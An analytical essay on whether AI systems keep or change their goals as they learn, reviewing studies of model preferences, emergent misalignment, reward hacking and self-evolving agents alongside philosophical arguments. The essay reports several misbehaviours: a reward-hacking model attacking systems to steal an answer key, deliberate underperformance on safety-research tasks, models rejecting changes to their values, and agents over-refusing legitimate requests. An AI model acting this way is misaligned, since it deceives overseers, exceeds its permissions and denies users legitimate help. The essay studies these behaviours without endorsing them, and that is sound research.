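In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of events and had them answer "A" or "B" to indicate which they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

To turn the answers into a utility function, the researchers assumed that how much a model wants an outcome varies from one question to the next, around an average μ (mu) with a variance σ² (sigma squared). The chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

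P = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ (phi) gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a certain point. Suppose a parrot has an average of 1, a kayak has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The number in the brackets is 1, and 84 percent of the curve lies below 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84 percent of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit some of the answers. If they also predict the remaining answers, the model's preferences are coherent.

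Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge had more coherent preferences. Some models had circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25 percent expected if each choice were made by coin flip. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

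These results come from comparing different models rather than following one model as it learned. As with graduates and non-graduates, the models may differ in more than ability. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had preferences more similar to each other's, and they suspect this is because the models share a large amount of training text. The models may have picked up similar preferences from that text rather than from becoming more able.

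Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to evaluate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more likely to reject futures that reversed their strongest preferences. We would expect this from a goal-directed agent if Omohundro and Bostrom are right, but the researchers say the result doesn't show that present models actively resist having their values changed.

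### Choices without effort

Some of the preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones, although it may deny such a preference if asked directly. But these were single-letter answers, given without reasoning first. In a comment quoted in the online discussion *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika reported that such ratios came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. The immediate and reasoned answers can't both be the model's settled view, and the method doesn't show which would guide a decision about real lives.

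*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving a certain number of lives in a particular country. Three other language models compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

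Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better when the instructions stressed how important it was to perform well. Those entries won 76.8 percent of comparisons with entries written under the usual instructions. Entries written to benefit a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent against entries with no cause attached. The work could therefore vary with what a sponsor promised, but it did not vary with how the model ranked the promises. Many of the low-ranked outcomes also involved saving lives, so the contrast with the preferred outcomes may have been too mild to make a difference.

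Preferences seem to affect which task a model takes on. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. For example, a model might choose between alphabetizing 20 words and alphabetizing 40. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, like alphabetizing, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

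More capable models had a stronger aversion to tedium, and their preferences were again stronger and more coherent. When the tasks came from different occupations, models tended to agree with others of similar capability. This suggests that both what models prefer and how consistently they prefer it vary with capability. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so the purpose of the training doesn't easily explain the aversion.

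### Insecure code

Researchers often test whether learning changes a model's values by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code written in response to programming requests. The models then wrote insecure code themselves, but they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, one model advised a bored user to take random expired medicines and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow lesson to unrelated subjects emergent misalignment.

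Betley's team also fine-tuned models on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational. Neither led the models to give harmful advice. The result for secure code shows that more training in programming alone doesn't cause the effect. The educational code is a better test of whether the skill was responsible, because those models also practised writing insecure code. The difference was that a computer security student who asks for a flawed program gets what she wants, while someone who asks for a working program and receives a flawed one may be harmed by it. Skill in writing insecure code was therefore not enough to make the models give harmful advice.

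Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, repeated this kind of experiment on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and hostility to humanity, using only questions unrelated to the subject of the training.

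They measured each change as a share of the room a model had to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before the fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. If a model gave bad answers 20 percent of the time before and 60 percent after, the shift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The table gives the average shift for each model, along with the change in its average score on tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of internal numbers.

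| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | +0.2 |

Most of the models behaved much worse after the training, although none became much more capable. Some of Ministral's bad answers may have come from its loss of ability, but Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability and shifted less than half as far. Model size made no clear difference. The two newest models changed least, though the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of Qwen3.8-27B, which may explain why it hardly changed.

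For 12 of the 13 sets, the researchers also trained a second copy of each model on the same questions with good answers. These copies showed almost no shift, so the bad answers, not the questions or the fine-tuning itself, must have caused the change. But a model that learns correct financial advice acquires a different skill from one that learns incorrect advice. The educational code separates the skill from its use more cleanly because the same skill appeared in two settings.

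Some of the eight behaviours are also better evidence about values than others. A model that states more falsehoods after learning incorrect advice may have become less accurate without any change in its preferences. It is harder to explain increased hostility to humanity as a loss of accuracy. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set, so another run could have given somewhat different figures.

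The insecure code had a weaker effect here than in the original experiment. The eight models gave essentially no misaligned answers, on average, to the eight standard questions from Betley's team, although their shift on discrimination was 0.18. Whether researchers find emergent misalignment can therefore depend on which models they train and what they ask.

### What the examples imply

Domingues and colleagues describe several competing explanations for the spread. One is that a model has already learned from its training text how malicious people talk, and the fine-tuning strengthens this "persona". Another is that the model responds to the intention the examples imply. Slipping security flaws into a stranger's program suggests an intent to harm, but writing them for a class doesn't.

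A later experiment by some of the same researchers used harmless examples and fits both explanations. According to Astral Codex Ten, they trained a model to call birds by their nineteenth-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model then began to express nineteenth-century opinions in general, such as the view that a woman's place is in the home. Knowing an old bird name is no reason to hold this view, but someone who routinely used the name probably lived when the view was common.

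*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the persona explanation. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, and similar prompts produce similar lists. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used these lists to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the training examples. After fine-tuning, the nearest prompts drew the most malicious answers, and the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73.

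The format of the examples also mattered. Bad medical advice produced much less misalignment when Li and colleagues rewrote it as computer code with the same content. Across all the models and sets of examples they tested, the code versions had about half the effect of the advice or conversation versions. By contrast, when a prompt told a model to play an evil character, its malicious behavior didn't decline with distance. This difference is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil persona, though a partial change could still be strongest near the examples that caused it.

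Distance helps predict where the training will have an effect, but not what the effect will be. Domingues and colleagues trained some copies on good answers to the same questions the other copies were trained on. These copies were just as close to any test prompt, yet they didn't become malicious, so the explanation also has to include what the answers were like.

The change may not be very stable. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but differences in answer length turned out to explain most of this recovery. After removing those differences, the experimenters could make models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. Someone who tested the model only once could mistake a temporary effect of the latest examples for a lasting value.

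### Learning to win

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. This can teach real skills, but if the scoring has loopholes, it can also teach the model to cheat. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks they knew had loopholes (Qi, Wright and colleagues, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026).

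The model learned to cheat, and in simulated tests of computer security it attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such unauthorised attacks. But when a test had no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving, the trained model seemed as well behaved as could be hoped. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with training on the insecure code, whose effects spread to medicines and history. Here the misbehaviour spread only from graded tasks to other graded tasks, although the researchers could bring it out elsewhere by telling the model it would be graded.

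The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly. If that reasoning is a fair guide, the model may have gained a final goal that ordinary tests would miss because they offer nothing to win. Or it may have learned a narrower habit of doing whatever works when a grader is present. Either would produce the behaviour that Qi and colleagues saw, much as running to the right and looking for the coin produced the same behaviour.

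The comparison with the earlier version shows that the training mattered, but it probably taught the model useful skills along with cheating. A better control would be a third version trained for as long on tasks without loopholes. If it became equally skilled and never attacked anyone, the cheating would be the cause of the attacks. Qi and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, "inoculation prompting", or telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. Like the educational label on the insecure code, this changes what the examples imply about the model's conduct without removing the skill.

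OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with 16 percent in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The gap was associated with ethical doubts in the model's written reasoning. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, the gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find its exact cause.

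The training method can affect the values a model expresses even when the examples stay the same. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) tracked the values that models expressed in the later stages of training, after they had learned to predict text. In one experiment, they controlled which values the preferred answers expressed, then trained models on those answers by different methods. The models ended up expressing different values despite learning from the same preferences. A change in a model's values may therefore come from the training method, as well as from the skill it learned or the kind of examples it learned from.

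### Learning from its own work

In all these experiments, people chose the examples or set the tasks, but a self-improving system would learn partly from its own output. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes models that trained on data they had generated themselves. The researchers checked every ten steps how safely the models responded to harmful requests, and found that all of them gradually became less safe.

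Harmless experience can have a similar effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, as they learned from up to 800 steps of experience. The agents became less safe even when they learned only from benign tasks. The main cause seemed to be experience that focused on getting a task done.

This is closer to ordinary learning than the insecure code, because nobody showed the agents anything harmful. But greater skill alone may not explain why their values seemed to weaken. The agents trained on harmless tasks that were all completed, so they also saw many examples of doing what someone asked. Suppose an agent has booked hundreds of trips and filled in hundreds of forms, and a user then asks it to forge a doctor's note. The agent has no experience of refusing a request. It may agree because it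 now gives completing tasks more weight than preventing harm, which would be a change of values, or because it no longer notices that this request is different.

The agents behaved more safely when the researchers added experience of refusing, which suggests that the mixture of examples mattered. However, the agents also began to refuse requests they should have accepted. A safety test that counted only refusals of harmful requests would have missed this.

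An agent can also learn without any change to its model's weights, by revising its notes, its memory and the tools it has made. *SEABench* (2026) introduces a set of tests for such agents. It argues that earlier studies focused on changes to the weights or on tools that agents made and reused immediately, and relied on existing tests that miss the effects of long-term learning. The new tests are designed to follow agents over longer periods and to determine whether the agents' own changes caused a safety failure.

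Stroganov found that honesty survived as a stated value, but this doesn't show what happens to such an agent's conduct. Its instructions could still list honesty as a value while its notes filled up with shortcuts that had worked. To separate the effect of skill from that of the kind of experience, researchers could give one copy of an agent a record of completed tasks only, and another copy a record of the same tasks plus some requests it had rightly refused. They could then train both until they did equally well on new, harmless tasks, and ask each to forge the doctor's note.

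## What the human evidence can show about a self-improving AI

People become more capable and also think about what they want, so both sides of the debate about self-improving AI appeal to them. One argument from human experience goes like this:

1. People learn a great deal over their lives and mostly keep their final goals.
2. A self-improving AI resembles people in whatever makes them keep their goals.
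3. So a self-improving AI will mostly keep its final goals.

Tegmark argues for the opposite view:

1. People often change their goals as they learn and grow wiser.
2. Nothing shows that this stops above some level of intelligence.
3. A self-improving AI resembles people in whatever makes them change their goals.
4. So we can't assume that a self-improving AI will keep its final goals.

Tegmark doesn't state the third step, but his argument needs it, just as the first argument needs its second step.

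The opening premises conflict less than they seem to, because someone who keeps nine of her ten final goals has mostly kept them but has still changed. In the American surveys, students' life goals shifted by a fraction of a standard deviation, and supporters of either premise could cite that result.

Tegmark's main example is growing up, when people become more intelligent and often drop their childhood goals. But growing up also changes their bodies and circumstances. A girl who ignores boys at nine and thinks about them constantly at fifteen has learned a lot in between, but puberty is the more likely cause. Tegmark adds that there may be hints that more intelligent people are more prone to change their goals, but he cites no study. His second premise is true, but there is also no evidence that the changes continue above human intelligence. The premise supports his warning against assuming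 that goals stay fixed, but not a prediction that they will change.

Human cases can refute the claim that every intelligent agent keeps exactly the same final goals as it learns, even if AI is nothing like us. If Katsafanas gained a final goal by running, that claim is false. To predict what an AI will do from human cases, we also need to know whether it is like a person in the relevant respects.

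### Where goals are stored and what changes them

In standard decision theory, an agent's utility function is separate from its beliefs. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, gives the example of a trip to buy orange juice. If you learn that the juice aisle is empty, the trip becomes less attractive, but you like juice as much as before. This separation lets an agent keep improving its beliefs without changing its goal, unless it replaces a concept the goal depends on, as the AI that believed in souls did.

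People seem to come to value some things for their own sake that they first valued only as a means to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who drives to the same grocery store a hundred times, grows fond of the route and misses it after moving to another city.

Language models are more like people in this respect, because the same billions of numbers hold what a model knows and whatever leads it to prefer one answer to another. If a self-improving AI is a language model, it lacks the separation between knowledge and goals that would have protected its goals, and this favours Tegmark's analogy.

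Where an AI's goals are stored doesn't determine which process changes them. An engineer could keep the goals in one file and the knowledge in another, and still let the same training method rewrite both. A language model could also keep its internal numbers fixed and learn only by adding to its notes. In people, one experience often affects both skill and motivation. Listening to music may have taught Bill to follow a symphony and also made him love it. Training on insecure code likewise changed both what models could do and how they behaved, but it didn't change both when the code was labeled as educational. So a shared learning process makes a change of values possible but not certain.

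Further training could change an AI's values more than study changes a student's. People still want food, sleep and company however long they study, because schooling doesn't remove the bodily causes of those wants. Further training can alter any of a language model's parameters, unless developers keep some of them fixed. But developers can also include training examples of the behaviour they want to preserve, whereas universities don't usually try to preserve the values students arrive with.

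### One goal or many

An agent with only one final goal has no other motive that changing that goal could serve. A person has many motives, and experience can strengthen one at the expense of another. A young lawyer may want both a successful career and close friends. Her job gives her daily practice at winning cases and leaves little time for her friends, so after ten years she may care more about winning than about them. Tegmark's analogy is therefore stronger for an AI with conflicting motives.

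The argument for goal preservation explains why an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but not why an AI would have a fixed goal. Humans became far more capable than other apes without one. We plan for whatever we happen to want, such as cooking dinner or finding a job, and few of us have a single lifelong goal that all our plans serve. An AI might likewise learn to plan well in general and still be open to persuasion about which goals to pursue.

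One reply is that an agent with unstable goals has reason to make them stable. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) discusses an example by the philosopher Sharon Street. A woman called Hortense, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic, but she knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel. To carry out her plan, she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. On Tuesday she will know the whole plan and try to defeat it, so it would be easier to pay for the anaesthetic.

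An AI whose goals kept shifting would waste effort in the same way. It might do better by settling on a compromise among its goals, which it would then have reason to protect, but some of the original goals would count for less than before. Conflict between motives can therefore change an agent's goals at first and stabilize them later, if the agent can rewrite its own motives. People mostly can't, and many live with such conflicts all their lives.

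### Foreseeing a change and choosing it anyway

People tend to underestimate how much they will change, and they can't find out what a degree would do to them by trying it on a copy first. An AI that edits its own program might be able to test changes this way. It could save its current version, edit a copy, test the copy on thousands of choices and delete it if those choices didn't fit its current goals. This would give an AI trying to keep its goals a large advantage over people.

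The advantage has limits. Tests can miss a change, as they might have with the model that cheated only when it expected a grader. Today's models also don't run their own training. Developers decide what to change and which version to keep, and they may want to change a model's values.

An agent that is willing to change also won't resist a change in its goals just because it foresees one. People emigrate, go to university and have children even though they know these things can change what someone cares about. A very intelligent AI might knowingly accept such changes too.

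Education is doubtful evidence for this, because a student may know that university changes people and still expect to be an exception. Parenthood is better evidence, because most people who plan to have a child expect to love it. But they also expect to go on loving their partner and friends, even though the child will leave less time for them. Hardly anyone would have a child if they expected it to make them hate their partner, which is closer to what Tegmark's implant would do.

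So people often accept a new goal that leaves most of their old ones in place and refuse one that would reverse them. An agent that judged every change by its present goals could do the same, like the agents that accepted risky upgrades. Choosing to become a parent is therefore compatible with the argument for goal preservation, but it contradicts the stronger claim that a rational agent refuses every change it foresees in its goals.

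It is harder to explain people who want better values but can't yet say what those values are. Someone may spend a year in a monastery because she suspects that her present priorities are wrong. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked the mathematician Olle Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't similarly realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch to it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström answers that such an AI would never have had the goal of simply making paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper standard.

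This answer has the same problem as Stigler and Becker's theory of fixed tastes, because no observation could count against it. Häggström admits that it is partly circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The answer also wouldn't help the owner of the paperclip factory, who would lose the paperclips under either description.

### Many rounds of change

A person has one childhood and perhaps one university education, but an AI might improve itself many times. Whether this matters depends on how the changes to its goals add up. Suppose the first round changes how much the AI values some goal by 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as studying business changed how much American students valued helping others. The table shows three ways the later rounds could go.

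| What later rounds do | Total shift after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move it by 0.1 in the same direction | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Move it by 0.1 up or down at random (typical distance) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Move it in the same direction, each time by half as much as before | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Studies that follow people through one degree provide evidence only for the first column, where the three rows are the same. Political values become fairly stable after early adulthood, which seems to match the bottom row. But adults also change schools, friends and jobs less often as they get older, which may be why their values settle. An AI that kept rebuilding itself might never have a similarly stable period.

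Yudkowsky and Soares expect a self-modifying AI's goals to settle eventually, but think a small accident in its early thinking might decide which of its preferences prevails. They compare this to several people they know who trace their adult outlook to a particular thought on a particular day when they were about six. These people doubt that the same thought would have come to them two days later, or had the same effect. Their stories are weak evidence, since people may be wrong about what shaped them, but the argument depends only on early differences being able to grow.

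Yudkowsky and Soares think that once an AI's main preferences have stopped changing, more intelligence won't correct them, however odd they are. They imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it keeps making bad predictions about biology experiments, it has a reason to improve them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs. But they call its desire for giant cheesecakes self-endorsing, because when the AI examines that desire, it finds that the desire leads to giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants.

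Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a motive that an AI might not want to keep. An AI could start out with an impulse of curiosity because exploring helps it learn. Once it is intelligent enough to work out which investigations are worth the effort, it may remove the impulse as unnecessary. Many people would refuse to do this because they value being curious. If the AI had the impulse but no attachment to it, it would lose something it used to seek for its own sake as it became more capable. The argument that agents protect their goals doesn't apply to a motive that an agent acts on but doesn't want to keep.

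Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Tegmark that an AI's goals may change while its mind is unfinished, and with Omohundro that a mature AI will keep the goals it has. They don't expect those goals to be the ones its developers wanted.

Häggström pictures an AI's goals as following a path through the space of possible goals, and credits Stuart Armstrong with asking how many places such paths could end. If the orthogonality thesis holds in a strong form, a path could end at almost any goal. At the other extreme, every path might lead to the same goal. Paths could also lead to a limited number of end points, each attracting the AIs that start near it, or the goals might never settle. People raised in different cultures haven't arrived at a single set of values, but human lives may be too short to show where longer reflection would lead.

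### Whether intelligence includes questioning one's goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) think that a truly general intelligence would be able to question its goals. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has, from general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, including ethics. They argue that the usual argument that AI threatens human survival rests on confusing the two, because an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is only about instrumental intelligence.

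Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. It might realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why an AI that can have these thoughts couldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, and they see no reason why its reasoning should exclude ethics.

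Häggström agrees that the AI could consider this idea, but expects the AI to reject it. Greater intelligence doesn't make someone more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. The AI could also learn what people mean by "better" and agree that breaking the promise is worse in that sense, but it still wouldn't care, because it wants only to win at Go.

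Häggström also answers Tegmark's analogy. He suggests that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want, not because they are intelligent. That is why they try one kind of life after another and are easily influenced by others. An AI that knew exactly what it wanted would have no need to do this. Häggström thinks one of the closest human equivalents to such an AI is a heroin addict who robs his mother to buy the next dose. But many addicts desperately want to stop, as when a gambler asks a casino to ban her, so they are less single-minded than the AI he describes.

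Confusion does explain some changes in human goals. The Kate who discovered in an operating theatre that she had never liked surgery was confused about what she wanted. Confusion explains new parents less well, since someone who didn't love her child before it existed wasn't confused about her feelings. Like that Kate, language models don't seem to have a clear view of their preferences. GPT-4o, for example, may deny a preference it showed in its single-letter answers. If a clear view of its goals would stop an AI from revising them, today's models may not have that protection.

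Häggström accepts that his argument could fail if some moral truths are objective. For it to fail this way, there would have to be an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover it, and discovering it would have to make the agent act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and followers of Hume would reject the last. If each had a 50 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight.

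Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Even if it held, people might not be safe. If the correct morality required as much pleasure as possible, an AI might replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure per kilogram. People often know that something is wrong and do it anyway, which gives some reason to doubt the third condition.

### Learning an unfinished goal

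Petersen thinks an AI may have to revise its final goal because nobody can fully specify one in advance. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips no one can ever use because the AI has turned all the paper and people into more clips. A programmer can't answer every such question beforehand, so the AI would have to learn the remaining answers.

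This leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma, in which learning a new final goal looks impossible. If an AI changes its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal that it had all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

Petersen's solution is that an agent can revise its goals by making them fit together with each other and with its beliefs. For example, an AI may find that its instructions both require and forbid paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres. It doesn't need a further goal to see that something must change. Petersen compares this to Dickens's Scrooge, who comes to value warmth and company over money. Even if Scrooge wanted happiness all along, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hardly different from acquiring a new goal. The same could be true of Kate when she wanted a career but had no idea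 which one.

This is a plausible account of how an unfinished goal could change. But making an AI's goals fit together might not lead it towards human values, because cruel goals can also fit together. Petersen mentions a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

Petersen believes that an AI's situation would push it towards ethics. Software can easily make copies and new versions of itself, so an AI would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carried on its goals. Looking back, it would see itself as carrying on the goals of the people who made it. To complete its goal, it would study what they wanted, then what other people wanted, and try to reconcile it all. Petersen thinks this would amount to ethical reasoning, and puts the chance that superintelligent AIs will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He accepts that the argument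 doesn't cover an AI with a simple goal that someone could specify exactly, such as making objects of one precise shape from one alloy.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an AI that learns what its makers wanted will want the same thing. We know that evolution shaped us to pass on our genes, and we use contraceptives anyway. Tegmark takes this as a warning that an AI might understand the goal we gave it, find it as banal as we find endless reproduction, and look for ways around it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when people reflect on what they want, they judge by their present preferences. Most would rather love a few children than spend their lives at sperm or egg donor clinics.

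People who use contraceptives aren't giving up a final goal, because hardly anyone ever wanted to spread their genes as widely as possible for its own sake. People wanted sex, love and perhaps a few children, and contraceptives help them get the combination they prefer. So the example suggests that a training process can fail to give an agent the intended goal, but not that an intelligent agent will abandon a goal it already has.

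Petersen could reply that evolution didn't shape us to find out what it selected for, whereas developers could build an AI to ask what they meant. It would then matter whether the AI kept asking as it became more capable. If it stopped, knowing what humans wish would influence it no more than knowing about evolution influences us.

### Editing oneself and training a successor

These arguments mostly imagine a single agent that changes itself, but at present AI systems mainly help people build the next system. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main conclusions were that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the use of AI in research (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz,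 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Anthropic told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant rather than by doing research on its own, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training without help. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The study also measured only the speed of progress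 and its causes, and didn't test whether each model had the same values as the last.

An AI that edits itself chooses the change, and according to the argument for goal preservation, it has a reason to choose one that keeps its goals. An AI that helps to train a successor may only fix bugs or suggest experiments while people decide how the new model should behave. It has a reason to influence the successor's goals only if its own goals extend beyond its present task, such as finishing a program this afternoon, to later outcomes, such as less disease in 2050.

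Training a successor is more like teaching a student or raising a child than like studying. A mother can keep her values for life and still raise a son who shares few of them. Evidence that adults keep their goals as they learn is therefore little help in predicting whether successive AI models will share the same goals. An AI might also have more influence on its successor than a human teacher has on a student. American instructors' party affiliation had no detectable effect on their students' affiliation, but an AI that writes training examples helps determine its successor's internal numbers directly.

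A goal can also change over a series of models even if no model changes its own goals. If each model gave honesty slightly less weight than the one before, the losses would add up as they did over repeated upgrades. Developers could prevent this by testing every new model against the same standard and correcting any that fall short. This works only if people keep running the tests and can recognise the change.

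The difference between editing oneself and training a successor would shrink if AI took over the whole process. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. Such an AI would be free to give its successor the same goals, but it might not know how. If it were a language model, its goals would be mixed up with everything else in its weights, so it couldn't simply copy them into a new design. It would face the same problem its developers had faced with it, and if it cared enough about its goals, it might decide not to build the successor.
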